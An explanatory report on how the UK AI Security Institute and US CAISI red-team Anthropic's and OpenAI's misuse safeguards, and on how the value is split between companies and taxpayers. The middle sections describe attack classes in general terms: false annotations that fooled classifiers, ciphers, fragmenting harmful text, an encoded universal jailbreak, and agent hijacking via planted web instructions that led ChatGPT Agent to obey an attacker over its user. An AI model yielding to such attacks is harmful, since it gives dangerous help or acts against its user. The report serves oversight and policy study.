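# Who captures the value when government institutes red-team company AI safeguards

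## How government safeguard testing works and how its value can be counted

Companies that build large AI models add safeguards against misuse. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), try to defeat those safeguards, tell the companies what they found, and test again after the companies make repairs. Taxpayers fund the testers, and the companies take part voluntarily. The companies, the state and the public all stand to gain, though in different ways and amounts. Most of what outsiders know about the work comes from the institutes and companies involved.

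### Safeguards, and the attempt to break them

A safeguard is a protection that a developer adds to stop people misusing a model. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, such as one for help growing a dangerous pathogen. Other safeguards operate outside the model. A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful content. Usage monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, and developers can ban the accounts behind them. Developers layer these safeguards, so an attacker who gets past the model's refusals must still get the answer past the classifier without raising enough suspicion to be banned.

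Safeguard red-teaming is an authorised attempt to defeat a model's safeguards in order to find and report their weaknesses. Testers often aim for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests its safeguards should block. This would be more useful to a criminal than a method that works on only one question, because it could help them through a whole project without a new jailbreak at each step.

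A capability evaluation, unlike a safeguard test, measures what a model can do. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises one that the American and British institutes ran jointly before the model's release in December 2024. Safeguards interfere with this kind of test, because when a model refuses a virology question, evaluators learn little about its knowledge of virology. They therefore often work with the safeguards off.

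Safeguard tests and capability tests are easy to confuse because both use helpful-only models, versions without refusal training that developers give to trusted testers. In safeguard tests, these models show what the answer would have been without safeguards, so testers can judge how much of it a jailbreak extracted. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by July 2026, but neither total separates the two kinds of test, so neither measures how much safeguard red-teaming the institutes have done.

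### The two institutes

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that "security" better matched a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the prime minister split up the department's functions and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

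The AI Security Institute is large for a body of its kind. DSIT (2026) reported that it had over 100 technical staff, and the institute counts former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) earmarks for testing new systems, research and technical standards. That would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if it were all spent in one year, but the yearly increase would be smaller if it were spread over several.

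The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, founded after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reformed it into CAISI in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", its official name became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) and the body's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, both use the new name. CAISI is still the clearer name, because the body did its best-documented safeguard work under it.

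CAISI's allocation is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to an Associated Press story that WSOC-TV carried on 30 November 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A bill before Congress would double that amount, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

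CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, stepped down after three months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had also stopped publishing its research, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the value of its work.

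### Access by agreement

Neither institute can compel a developer to submit a model, so testing depends on agreements with developers. The first American agreements date from 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, each signed a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

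Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined them in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then renegotiated their own terms to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier developer was now taking part.

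The stated purposes had also shifted. The 2024 announcement focused on safety research and ways to reduce risk. In 2026 NIST mentioned "voluntary product improvements" as well, but added the aim of giving government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition. It said that the agreements supported testing in classified environments. It also noted that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, which suggests that much of this access serves capability evaluation.

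Britain similarly relies on goodwill. DSIT says UK AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers, and Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft had announced one alongside its American deal. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the minister saying in a parliamentary debate in June 2026 that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access".

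### One engagement, from access to publication

The companies give the fullest descriptions of an engagement in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025. Each company was describing work that reflects well on it, but their accounts of the procedure agree closely. UK AISI has also confirmed the central point, that it received non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

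Before testing starts, only the company knows how its defences work, and it decides how much to share with the testers. Anthropic gave testers prototypes of safeguards before launch, models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on the defences' design and known weaknesses, and its content policy, including specific prohibited requests. OpenAI gave UK AISI a similar package and also switched off selected protections, including the system that bans accounts, so that testers could probe one component at a time.

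Testers then develop an attack against a model without safeguards and refine it as the defences go back on. Anthropic let them read its classifier's scores directly, which helps a lot because an outside attacker usually learns only whether a request got through. A tester who sees a harm score fall from, for example, 0.95 to 0.80 knows that a blocked attempt was still an improvement, and can push further in that direction by hand or with an automated search. OpenAI offered a comparable view by showing testers the chain of thought of its monitoring models, which is the written reasoning they produce before reaching a verdict. When an attack works, the institute for a while knows about a weakness in the product that the company does not.

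OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of these privileges, and that some of the failures would be much harder for a malicious user to reach. The company has an interest in saying so, but the point is correct as far as it goes. A break under test conditions proves that a weakness exists but gives little indication of how soon a criminal would find it.

The report gives the company the attack method. OpenAI's staff triaged reports as they arrived and met UK AISI roughly once a week, while Anthropic was in daily contact during critical phases. The institute and the company then both have working instructions for defeating the safeguards on a product that may already be on sale. That is a good reason to keep the method secret, but it also means customers face a risk they cannot see.

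The company alone is responsible for fixing the flaw. It may change code, correct how it enforces a policy, retrain a classifier or redesign the whole safeguard system. The institute can advise, but it learns what has changed only from the company's explanation or its own next round of attacks.

That next round is the retest, which can show that finding a jailbreak now takes more skill or triggers more moderation flags, which in ordinary use would probably lead to a ban. It cannot establish that every jailbreak is gone. The institute and the company both see this evidence, but outsiders see it only if someone publishes it.

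Publication is the last step and passes on the least information. In September 2025, the companies published the details. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short notice that contains no findings and directs readers to the company posts, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same. Readers learn from those posts what kinds of attack succeeded, but they can't reproduce the attacks or check how well the fixes held.

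Real engagements are less orderly than this sequence. Testers found flaws in Anthropic's classifiers both before and after deployment. UK AISI began working with OpenAI in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, in July and the GPT-5 model in August. That work included several rounds of attack and repair.

### What each side may gain, and what it pays

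The company may learn of vulnerabilities before criminals exploit them. It may also get the labour of specialists who combine machine learning with intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and who are hard to hire. Testing may make the company more credible to customers and legislators, and OpenAI lists "accountability and trust" among the benefits. In return, the company gives up engineers' time, builds special configurations for the testers, and lets outsiders handle trade secrets and unprotected models, which could lead to a leak.

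The state may gain expertise from working on systems nobody else outside the company can examine, early warning of what is coming and how well the defences hold, and perhaps leverage, meaning the ability to use its access or knowledge to change what a company does. In return, it pays for salaries and computing. It also commits scarce experts, who can't do other work while they are testing one company's classifier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told Congress that experts in testing and evaluation could easily earn more in private industry, FedScoop reported.

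The public may get safer products, and also shared methods if what the testers learn reaches other developers. The second kind of benefit is called a spillover because it goes to people outside the collaboration. The public pays for the testing through taxes and bears the risk from known flaws until they are fixed.

The two governments describe the purpose of the work differently. UK AISI aims both to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. NIST says CAISI's task is to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks". Benefiting companies is therefore almost the whole stated purpose of the American programme, so a large private gain would not by itself show that the programme had gone wrong.

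### Value created, value captured and additionality

Value created is the total benefit the work produces for everyone. Value capture is the share of that benefit that one party keeps. Additionality is what the government's testing achieved beyond what the company would have found or paid for anyway. It is much harder to observe than the other two.

An invented example shows how they interact. An institute spends £1 million testing a company's safeguards, and the company spends £0.4 million supporting the work. The testers report ten flaws, and the company fixes them all. Suppose the company would have found six by itself, at a cost of £0.1 million each, and each flaw it missed would have cost it £0.25 million in lost business and caused £1 million of harm to other people. The second column changes only the number of flaws the company would have found itself, from six to nine.

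| | Company would have found 6 of 10 | Company would have found 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing costs the company avoids | £0.6m | £0.9m |
| Harm to the company avoided | £1.0m | £0.25m |
| Harm to other people avoided | £4.0m | £1.0m |
| **Value created** | **£5.6m** | **£2.15m** |
| Captured by the company | £1.6m (29%) | £1.15m (53%) |
| Captured by the public | £4.0m (71%) | £1.0m (47%) |
| Company's gain after its own costs | £1.2m | £0.75m |
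| Public's gain after taxes spent | £3.0m | £0 |

In both columns, the institute files the same ten reports and the company makes the same ten repairs, so a press release could describe the two cases identically. But the public has a net gain of £3 million in the first case and breaks even in the second, where the company keeps the entire net gain. The table leaves out the cost of the repairs and the value of credibility, spillovers and what officials learn, any of which could change the split.

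It is harder to tell what the companies would have found without the institutes. OpenAI says outside analysis helps it spot issues it "might otherwise miss", but also that its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns. Anthropic runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but considers expert teams better suited to subtle attacks that demand deep technical knowledge. Neither company estimated how many of the institutes' discoveries its other testers would have made. If a company would have found a flaw three months later anyway, the institute's contribution is three months less exposure to that flaw.

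## What the testers found at Anthropic and OpenAI, and what was fixed

Any estimate of the value of the institutes' testing depends on which flaws they found and what the companies did about them. In their September 2025 posts, the companies describe the attacks only in general terms, because working details would help criminals, and give only one attack success rate between them.

### Anthropic's classifiers

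The testing at Anthropic concentrated on its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for jailbreaks. Anthropic generates their training examples from a written set of rules, or constitution. CAISI and UK AISI each tested several versions of the classifiers as Anthropic changed the design, on models including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Anthropic gives five examples of what the testers found. One was a weakness to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions or false information in text that a model will read. A classifier is also a model, so an attacker can try to fool it in the same way as Claude. The testers found that certain annotations, such as a false claim that a human had already reviewed the material, could get content past the classifier entirely. Anthropic says it has patched these flaws.

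In three other examples, testers disguised harmful content. In one, they rewrote harmful requests with ciphers and substituted characters. In another, they broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer passage, a method they had tailored to Anthropic's defences. In the third, they built a universal jailbreak that encoded whole harmful exchanges in a form that Anthropic's standard detection missed.

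All three attacks depend on Claude being able to interpret something that the classifier can't. If Claude can decode a disguised request and the classifier can't, the request gets through, and the answer may come back in the same disguise. This could become a bigger problem as models improve, because a more capable model can decode more disguises, so the classifiers have to improve with it.

The encoded universal jailbreak had the largest effect. If Anthropic had only taught its classifiers to recognise that encoding, an attacker could have switched to another. Anthropic decided that the weakness lay in the design and says the discovery led it to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguard architecture to deal with the whole class of attack. Its post doesn't describe the new architecture or give the jailbreak's success rate before and after the change. Still, rebuilding a defence takes far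 more engineering time than patching it, and a company has little reason to do that just for a favourable blog post. The redesign is therefore better evidence of a serious flaw than the post's praise for the testers.

The fifth example was an automated attack system that testers built to improve a jailbreak over many attempts. They used it to turn a fairly ineffective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic said only that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, so it had apparently not finished the repair when it published.

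The other fixes are hard to judge from outside the company. Anthropic reports no retest results for any individual fix. It says its improved detection can block disguised content "regardless of encoding method", but no finite set of tests could establish that, because attackers can always invent another encoding.

The institutes also challenged Anthropic's assumptions about what evidence it needs to decide that its safeguards are good enough, how it monitors models after release and how quickly it can respond to a new attack. This advice could matter more than finding any one jailbreak, because it also affects how Anthropic assesses later models. Anthropic calls the advice "invaluable" but gives no example of a decision that changed because of it.

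Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" collectively, so outsiders can't tell which institute found what. Both governments have claimed credit for the results. NIST attributed the improvements at Anthropic and OpenAI to CAISI's research and evaluations, done in partnership with UK AISI. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by UK AISI's director, lists the work at both companies among the institute's ten main achievements. It describes the work as biosecurity red-teaming, a detail that Anthropic's post leaves out.

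### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's work at OpenAI dealt with ChatGPT Agent, which visits websites on the user's behalf. The danger there is that the user may be the victim, whereas Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop users who want harmful help. The work therefore tested ordinary product security as much as safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI called it a preliminary step into a new kind of red-teaming.

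CAISI's team had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the team understand how the system was built, but they attacked the version OpenAI had already released. They found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during a user's session and to impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into.

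CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections in the product seemed to keep attackers from exploiting them. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows those instead of its user's. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

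The combined attack worked about half the time. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once in almost nine cases out of ten. But OpenAI doesn't say how many trials CAISI ran or what circumstances the attack required, so the danger to an ordinary user may have been much smaller.

A conventional software specialist might have found these two flaws and dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did, while a jailbreak specialist might never have looked for them. OpenAI says that finding the full attack required innovation from CAISI and methods from both fields. This is the most plausible case in either post of a flaw that the company would have missed by itself, although OpenAI does not say so.

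OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. It could probably act that quickly because the attack had several steps, so blocking any one of them would stop it, and because engineers can often fix a conventional software vulnerability with a specific code change. Agent hijacking has no comparable fix, because an agent has to read material from strangers to be useful. OpenAI doesn't say which step it blocked. If it fixed only the software vulnerabilities, agents would have remained as open to hijacking as before.

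The one-day figure also covers only the time after CAISI reported the flaws, which were already in a product people were using. OpenAI dates the collaboration to July 2025, the month it launched ChatGPT Agent, which suggests users faced the risk for weeks rather than months. OpenAI doesn't say whether it looked for signs that anyone else had exploited them.

### UK AISI's tests for biological misuse

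UK AISI's work at OpenAI also focused on harmful users, in this case people seeking help with biological misuse. From May 2025, a team of biosecurity experts and AI red-teamers searched for universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, testing individual responses and the product as a whole. OpenAI built custom configurations to follow up on the team's findings.

By August the institute had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, at least three a month. OpenAI says these led it to make engineering changes to the product, correct how it enforced its policies, and train its classifiers further.

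UK AISI found flaws in the configuration of OpenAI's product that could let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing the classifier alone would have missed these gaps, because the content never reached it. OpenAI considered the tests of the complete product especially useful for this reason, and changed the configuration to close the gaps.

OpenAI gives no example of an enforcement fix. An enforcement fault could lie in the code connecting the policy and the classifier, even if both are sound. For example, a monitor might correctly flag a request, but the system might then fail to block the answer or to count the flag against the user's account.

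UK AISI found a set of universal jailbreaks that worked against OpenAI's monitoring systems, some by hand and some with automated attacks. OpenAI trained its classifiers on the set to strengthen the monitors, and also used it to measure the improvement. The set should stay useful, since OpenAI can run the same attacks against each new version to check whether an old weakness has returned. But good results on these jailbreaks are weak evidence of general strength, because OpenAI trained its monitors to do well on them, and new attacks are needed to test whether the training carried over.

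UK AISI provided those new attacks in each round. By the end, it could still find universal jailbreaks that beat the full system, but doing so was much harder and triggered many more moderation flags. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the company had substantially strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI says that "some" of the reports led to each kind of fix, so it is unclear how many led to none. A few may have been duplicates or too minor to fix, or OpenAI may have accepted the risk.

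A separate test of GPT-5 shows why this kind of sustained attack is necessary. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio evaluated the model's capabilities, and OpenAI included the results in GPT-5's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and risks. With safeguards on, the model refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer written tasks and in its tests of the model as an agent. UK AISI was repeatedly finding ways around the safeguards that same summer, although SecureBio's result alone might have made them seem nearly perfect. Going by OpenAI's description, SecureBio's tasks measured biological ability and were not a determined attempt to defeat the safeguards.

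### How serious the flaws were

Neither company published severity ratings. When researchers disclose a flaw in conventional software, it often receives a public identifier and a score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage that could do. Nothing similar exists for the jailbreaks in the September posts, so readers can't judge their severity from the number of reports. A dozen reports could describe a dozen reliable ways to extract dangerous instructions, or one such method and eleven small gaps.

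It is also unclear how much to discount the findings for the testers' special access. The discount should be large for UK AISI's jailbreaks of the full OpenAI system, because a real attacker who triggered as many flags would probably have lost their account before finishing.

The discount should be smaller for configuration flaws. Content that passed through those gaps triggered no moderation, so an ordinary user who stumbled on one might have exploited it unnoticed. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent should also be discounted less, because the team demonstrated it against the released product. The team had learned about the architecture through early access, but a patient attacker could have learned some of that by using the product.

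Even for jailbreaks, attackers don't always need special access. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, already public techniques. In models as weakly defended as those two, a government tester with privileged access may find little that a determined amateur couldn't. The tester's advantage should be greatest against well-defended systems, where easy attacks no longer work.

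### Safeguard tests since September 2025

UK AISI's measurements support the companies' claim that some safeguards improved. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

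The improvement is also narrow. A 40-fold gain in a protected category is little evidence of how well the model resists other harmful requests. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting against a small group of dangers.

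This makes public claims about broken models hard to interpret. UK AISI attacked GPT-5's biological safeguards for months before OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers then claimed to have jailbroken it. Their claims would undermine OpenAI's account only if they had obtained the biological help that those safeguards were meant to block, which is much harder than getting the model to produce some other prohibited content.

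The institutes can't take credit for all of the improvement either. CyberScoop quoted OpenAI as saying that red-teaming for GPT-5 took more than 9,000 hours and involved over 400 external testers and experts. That total covers subjects from planning violent attacks to biological weapons, and OpenAI doesn't say what share of the hours was UK AISI's. Nobody has published a comparison of what each group found, so it isn't known whether the institute's small team found flaws that hundreds of others missed.

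In 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against criminal hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak elicited prohibited material for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

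These protections were separate from the biological ones of 2025, so the result doesn't show that the earlier repairs had failed. But it suggests that hardening a model against one danger gives limited protection against another, and that testers may have to start again with each new set of safeguards. Later in the year, AI Frontiers reported another universal jailbreak, which made GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, help with cyberattacks.

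Readers could easily overcount safeguard tests by including evaluations of a model's capabilities, such as the cyber evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI that OpenAI lists in GPT-5.5's system card.

The same caution applies to Google DeepMind. In late 2025, Beaumont announced a research partnership with the company that includes shared data and joint publications. Its subjects include monitoring models' written reasoning and studying AI's social, emotional and economic effects. This research may be valuable, but none of it involves trying to break Google's protections against misuse, and Beaumont doesn't credit the partnership with finding or fixing any vulnerabilities. He also mentions closer work with the Canadian developer Cohere but reports no safeguard findings from it.

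### How many vulnerabilities

British officials and commentators have given several imprecise totals for UK AISI's discoveries. Beaumont wrote that the institute's biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new universal jailbreaks. OpenAI had put its own figure at more than a dozen reports, and Anthropic published no count. One report can describe several vulnerabilities, so Beaumont's and OpenAI's figures may well not be comparable. If each report described just one, roughly another dozen or more vulnerabilities came from the work with Anthropic.

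In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed them before release. His written answer is reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. By the companies' own accounts, however, government testers were still finding flaws after release, so some fixes must have come when customers already had the product.

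Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, citing the 2025–26 annual report of the science department (DSIT). The performance section of that report mentions the models the institute tested and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* but gives no count of vulnerabilities, so Beaumont's review is the better source for the figure. Beaumont was also describing something narrower than Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who attribute the discoveries to pre-deployment evaluations of frontier models in general.

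In the same review, Beaumont says that a red-teaming exercise on AI agents with the security company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. That figure probably counts successful attacks, many of which would have exploited the same weakness, whereas the OpenAI figure counts written reports that the company's staff examined individually. Without an agreed unit, the totals can't be meaningfully added together or compared from year to year.

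The fixes are a better guide to value than the totals because they show what the companies thought was worth changing. The table lists the September 2025 findings and fixes as Anthropic and OpenAI reported them.

| Company | Tester | Access | Finding | Reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CAISI and UK AISI | Early classifiers, models from unprotected to fully protected, design documents, live classifier scores | False annotations bypassed the classifier | Patched |
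| Anthropic | CAISI and UK AISI | Same | Universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Redesign of the safeguard architecture |
| Anthropic | CAISI and UK AISI | Same | Ciphers and character substitutions hid harmful requests | Better detection of disguised content |
| Anthropic | CAISI and UK AISI | Same | Harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces | Targeted changes to filters |
| Anthropic | CAISI and UK AISI | Same | Automated system produced an effective universal jailbreak | Work under way at publication |
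| OpenAI | CAISI | Early access to ChatGPT Agent, then the released product | Two software flaws, combined with agent hijacking; about 50% success | Fixed within one business day |
| OpenAI | UK AISI | Safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance, monitors' reasoning, selected protections switched off | Content could enter or leave without triggering moderation | Changes to product configuration |
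| OpenAI | UK AISI | Same | Faults in policy enforcement, not described | Corrections to enforcement |
| OpenAI | UK AISI | Same | Universal jailbreaks of the monitoring systems | Monitors strengthened and measured against the jailbreaks |

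## The view that developers receive a public subsidy

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the products that CAISI and UK AISI helped them repair. Taxpayers paid the testers, and neither company has reported paying anything for the work. This looks like a subsidy, in which the state pays a cost that a business would otherwise pay.

No prominent critic seems to have argued in full that developers receive a public subsidy, but the case is simple. Anyone who sells a powerful AI model has to test its safeguards, and specialists who can do that are very expensive. UK AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team,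 told the Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

The company also owns the improvements. When OpenAI retrains a classifier on jailbreaks that UK AISI found, it keeps the better classifier and charges customers for the product that the classifier protects. Neither government has announced any royalty or stake in return.

Developers may be unable to buy some of what the testers know. A former intelligence officer may know how hostile groups have tried to obtain a pathogen, and a contractor who learned the same thing from classified work couldn't legally sell it to a software company. OpenAI says the partnership lets it "tap into their national security expertise", and Anthropic credits governments with "unique capabilities" in this area.

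The argument is stronger in Britain than in America, because both companies are American. Helping them is part of CAISI's job, and NIST says the center "has assisted American AI developers". British taxpayers have less reason to fund improvements to a foreign company's product, though British people also use it and would suffer from its misuse.

A few people have argued for parts of this view, though for other reasons. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay for outside assessment through a shared fund. Koivula and Tlaie worry that small private assessors depend on philanthropy or on the companies they assess. They don't claim that governments subsidise anyone.

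In a news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Marc Warner, chief executive of the British company Faculty AI, warned that the government could end up "red teaming everything". He wanted the UK institute to set standards that companies and other governments could test against. He was worried that the institute would build up a backlog, but his proposal would also move much of the work, and presumably the cost, to the companies.

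### Would the companies have found the flaws, or paid for them?

The argument combines the claim that the institutes save companies money with the claim that they supply knowledge nobody can buy. A company can gain either way, but both claims can't be true of the same finding. Public testing saves a company money only if the company would otherwise have bought similar testing, and in that case the public work adds little. If the knowledge couldn't be bought, the institutes add a great deal but replace no private spending.

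Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for similar work through bug bounties for universal jailbreaks, and the rewards have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. By July 2025 it was offering $25,000, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) puts the maximum at $35,000. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. The companies may value these discoveries more than they did, or they may have to offer more because jailbreaks now take longer to find.

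But a bounty couldn't have replaced all of the government testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) scheduled testing to start on 16 September, almost six weeks after the model's release and too late to find anything before launch. Anthropic gives bounty hunters free use of a model with the same classifiers as its latest public one, but its terms don't offer the live classifier scores and design documents that government testers received.

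Not every developer paid for jailbreaks. *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Google's reward programme for reports of AI misuse excluded jailbreaks. The Star reported that UK AISI had found safety gaps in Google's Gemini, but this did not save Google a bounty payment. Google might still have found the gaps with its own staff.

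The findings differ a lot in how easily the companies could have got them elsewhere. Ciphers and character substitutions are among the first things an experienced jailbreaker tries, so Anthropic would probably have heard about those weaknesses from somebody else. Someone would probably have found the gaps in OpenAI's configuration too, since an ordinary user could stumble on them.

The encoded universal jailbreak at Anthropic is harder to judge. Anthropic offers a bounty for this kind of attack, and an outsider might have found it later. But it was the government testers' version that prompted the redesign, which suggests that bounty hunters hadn't already exposed the problem.

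CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was probably the hardest to replace, because it combined conventional hacking with agent hijacking. A bounty for biological jailbreaks would not have covered it, and someone pursuing OpenAI's separate bounty for security flaws might have found only the software part.

### What the labour was worth

UK AISI's work at OpenAI is the only case with enough published figures to estimate a price, and even that estimate requires some guesses. One way is to price the reports as if OpenAI had bought them through its bounty. The estimate uses 13 reports, the fewest consistent with OpenAI's count of "more than a dozen", and assumes that each would have earned the full reward for a universal jailbreak. At the current reward of $50,000 each, the reports would have cost $650,000, or about £485,000 at $1.34 to the pound. At the 2025 reward, they would have cost half as much.

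This probably overstates what OpenAI would have paid. Some of the reports concerned configuration gaps rather than universal jailbreaks. In the GPT-5 bounty, OpenAI also offered the $25,000 only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, plus $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten test questions using several prompts. On those terms, UK AISI could have won at most $35,000 in main prizes, however many reports it sent.

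A bounty price can also understate the work involved, because the company pays only the people who succeed. If 50 people each spend a week on the challenge and one wins, the company gets 50 weeks of testing for one prize. UK AISI, by contrast, pays its staff whether or not an attack works.

The other way is to price the testers' time. OpenAI describes four months of work, from May to August 2025. The number of testers isn't public, so the estimate assumes five people working full-time, or 20 staff-months. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement from 2026, gives a top salary of £145,000. The institute also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the £74,605 of that salary that counts as base pay. Each tester would cost about £166,600 a year, and the 20 staff-months about £278,000, before employer's taxes, office costs and computing.

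OpenAI would have had to pay much more to hire the same people. Assuming it paid each of them $2 million a year, at the low end of "multimillion-dollar", the 20 months would have cost $3.3 million, or about £2.5 million.

The table compares these estimates with UK AISI's annual budget of about £66 million and with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives as $13.07 billion.

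| Estimate | Main assumptions | Value | Share of UK AISI's budget | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports at the 2026 bounty price | 13 reports, each earning $50,000 | £485,000 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Reports at the 2025 bounty price | 13 reports, each earning $25,000 | £243,000 | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| Time at UK AISI's pay | 5 people for 4 months, all on the top salary | £278,000 | 0.4% | 0.003% |
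| Time at company pay | 5 people for 4 months, at $2 million a year each | £2.5 million | 3.8% | 0.03% |

In 2025, OpenAI took in $650,000, the higher of the two bounty estimates, about every 26 minutes. It took in the $3.3 million in a little over two hours. Doubling the assumed size of the team would double the estimates based on time, but they would still be trivial compared with the company's revenue.

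The same is true at Anthropic. If each of the five findings in its post had earned the current maximum bounty, the company would have paid $175,000. That is about 0.004% of its 2025 revenue, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives as $4,585 million.

On the two pay estimates, most of the subsidy would come from the testers rather than from taxpayers. Taxpayers spend about £278,000 on work that OpenAI would have to pay £2.5 million for. The testers provide the other £2.2 million by accepting far less than they could earn elsewhere, presumably because they want to work for the public. Some might not take the same job at OpenAI even at the higher salary.

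OpenAI could easily pay for testing on this scale if a government charged for it. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which is based on its audited accounts. Saving a few million dollars at most is unlikely to be why it takes part. If the companies gain most from the arrangement, it must be because the testers' expertise is scarce or their work prevents expensive harm.

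### Scarce expertise and harm avoided

Scarce expertise can be worth far more than the salary of the person who has it. Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture after one finding, so learning about the underlying weakness was evidently worth far more to the company than a $35,000 prize. But the government's contribution is worth that much only if nobody else would have found the flaw in time.

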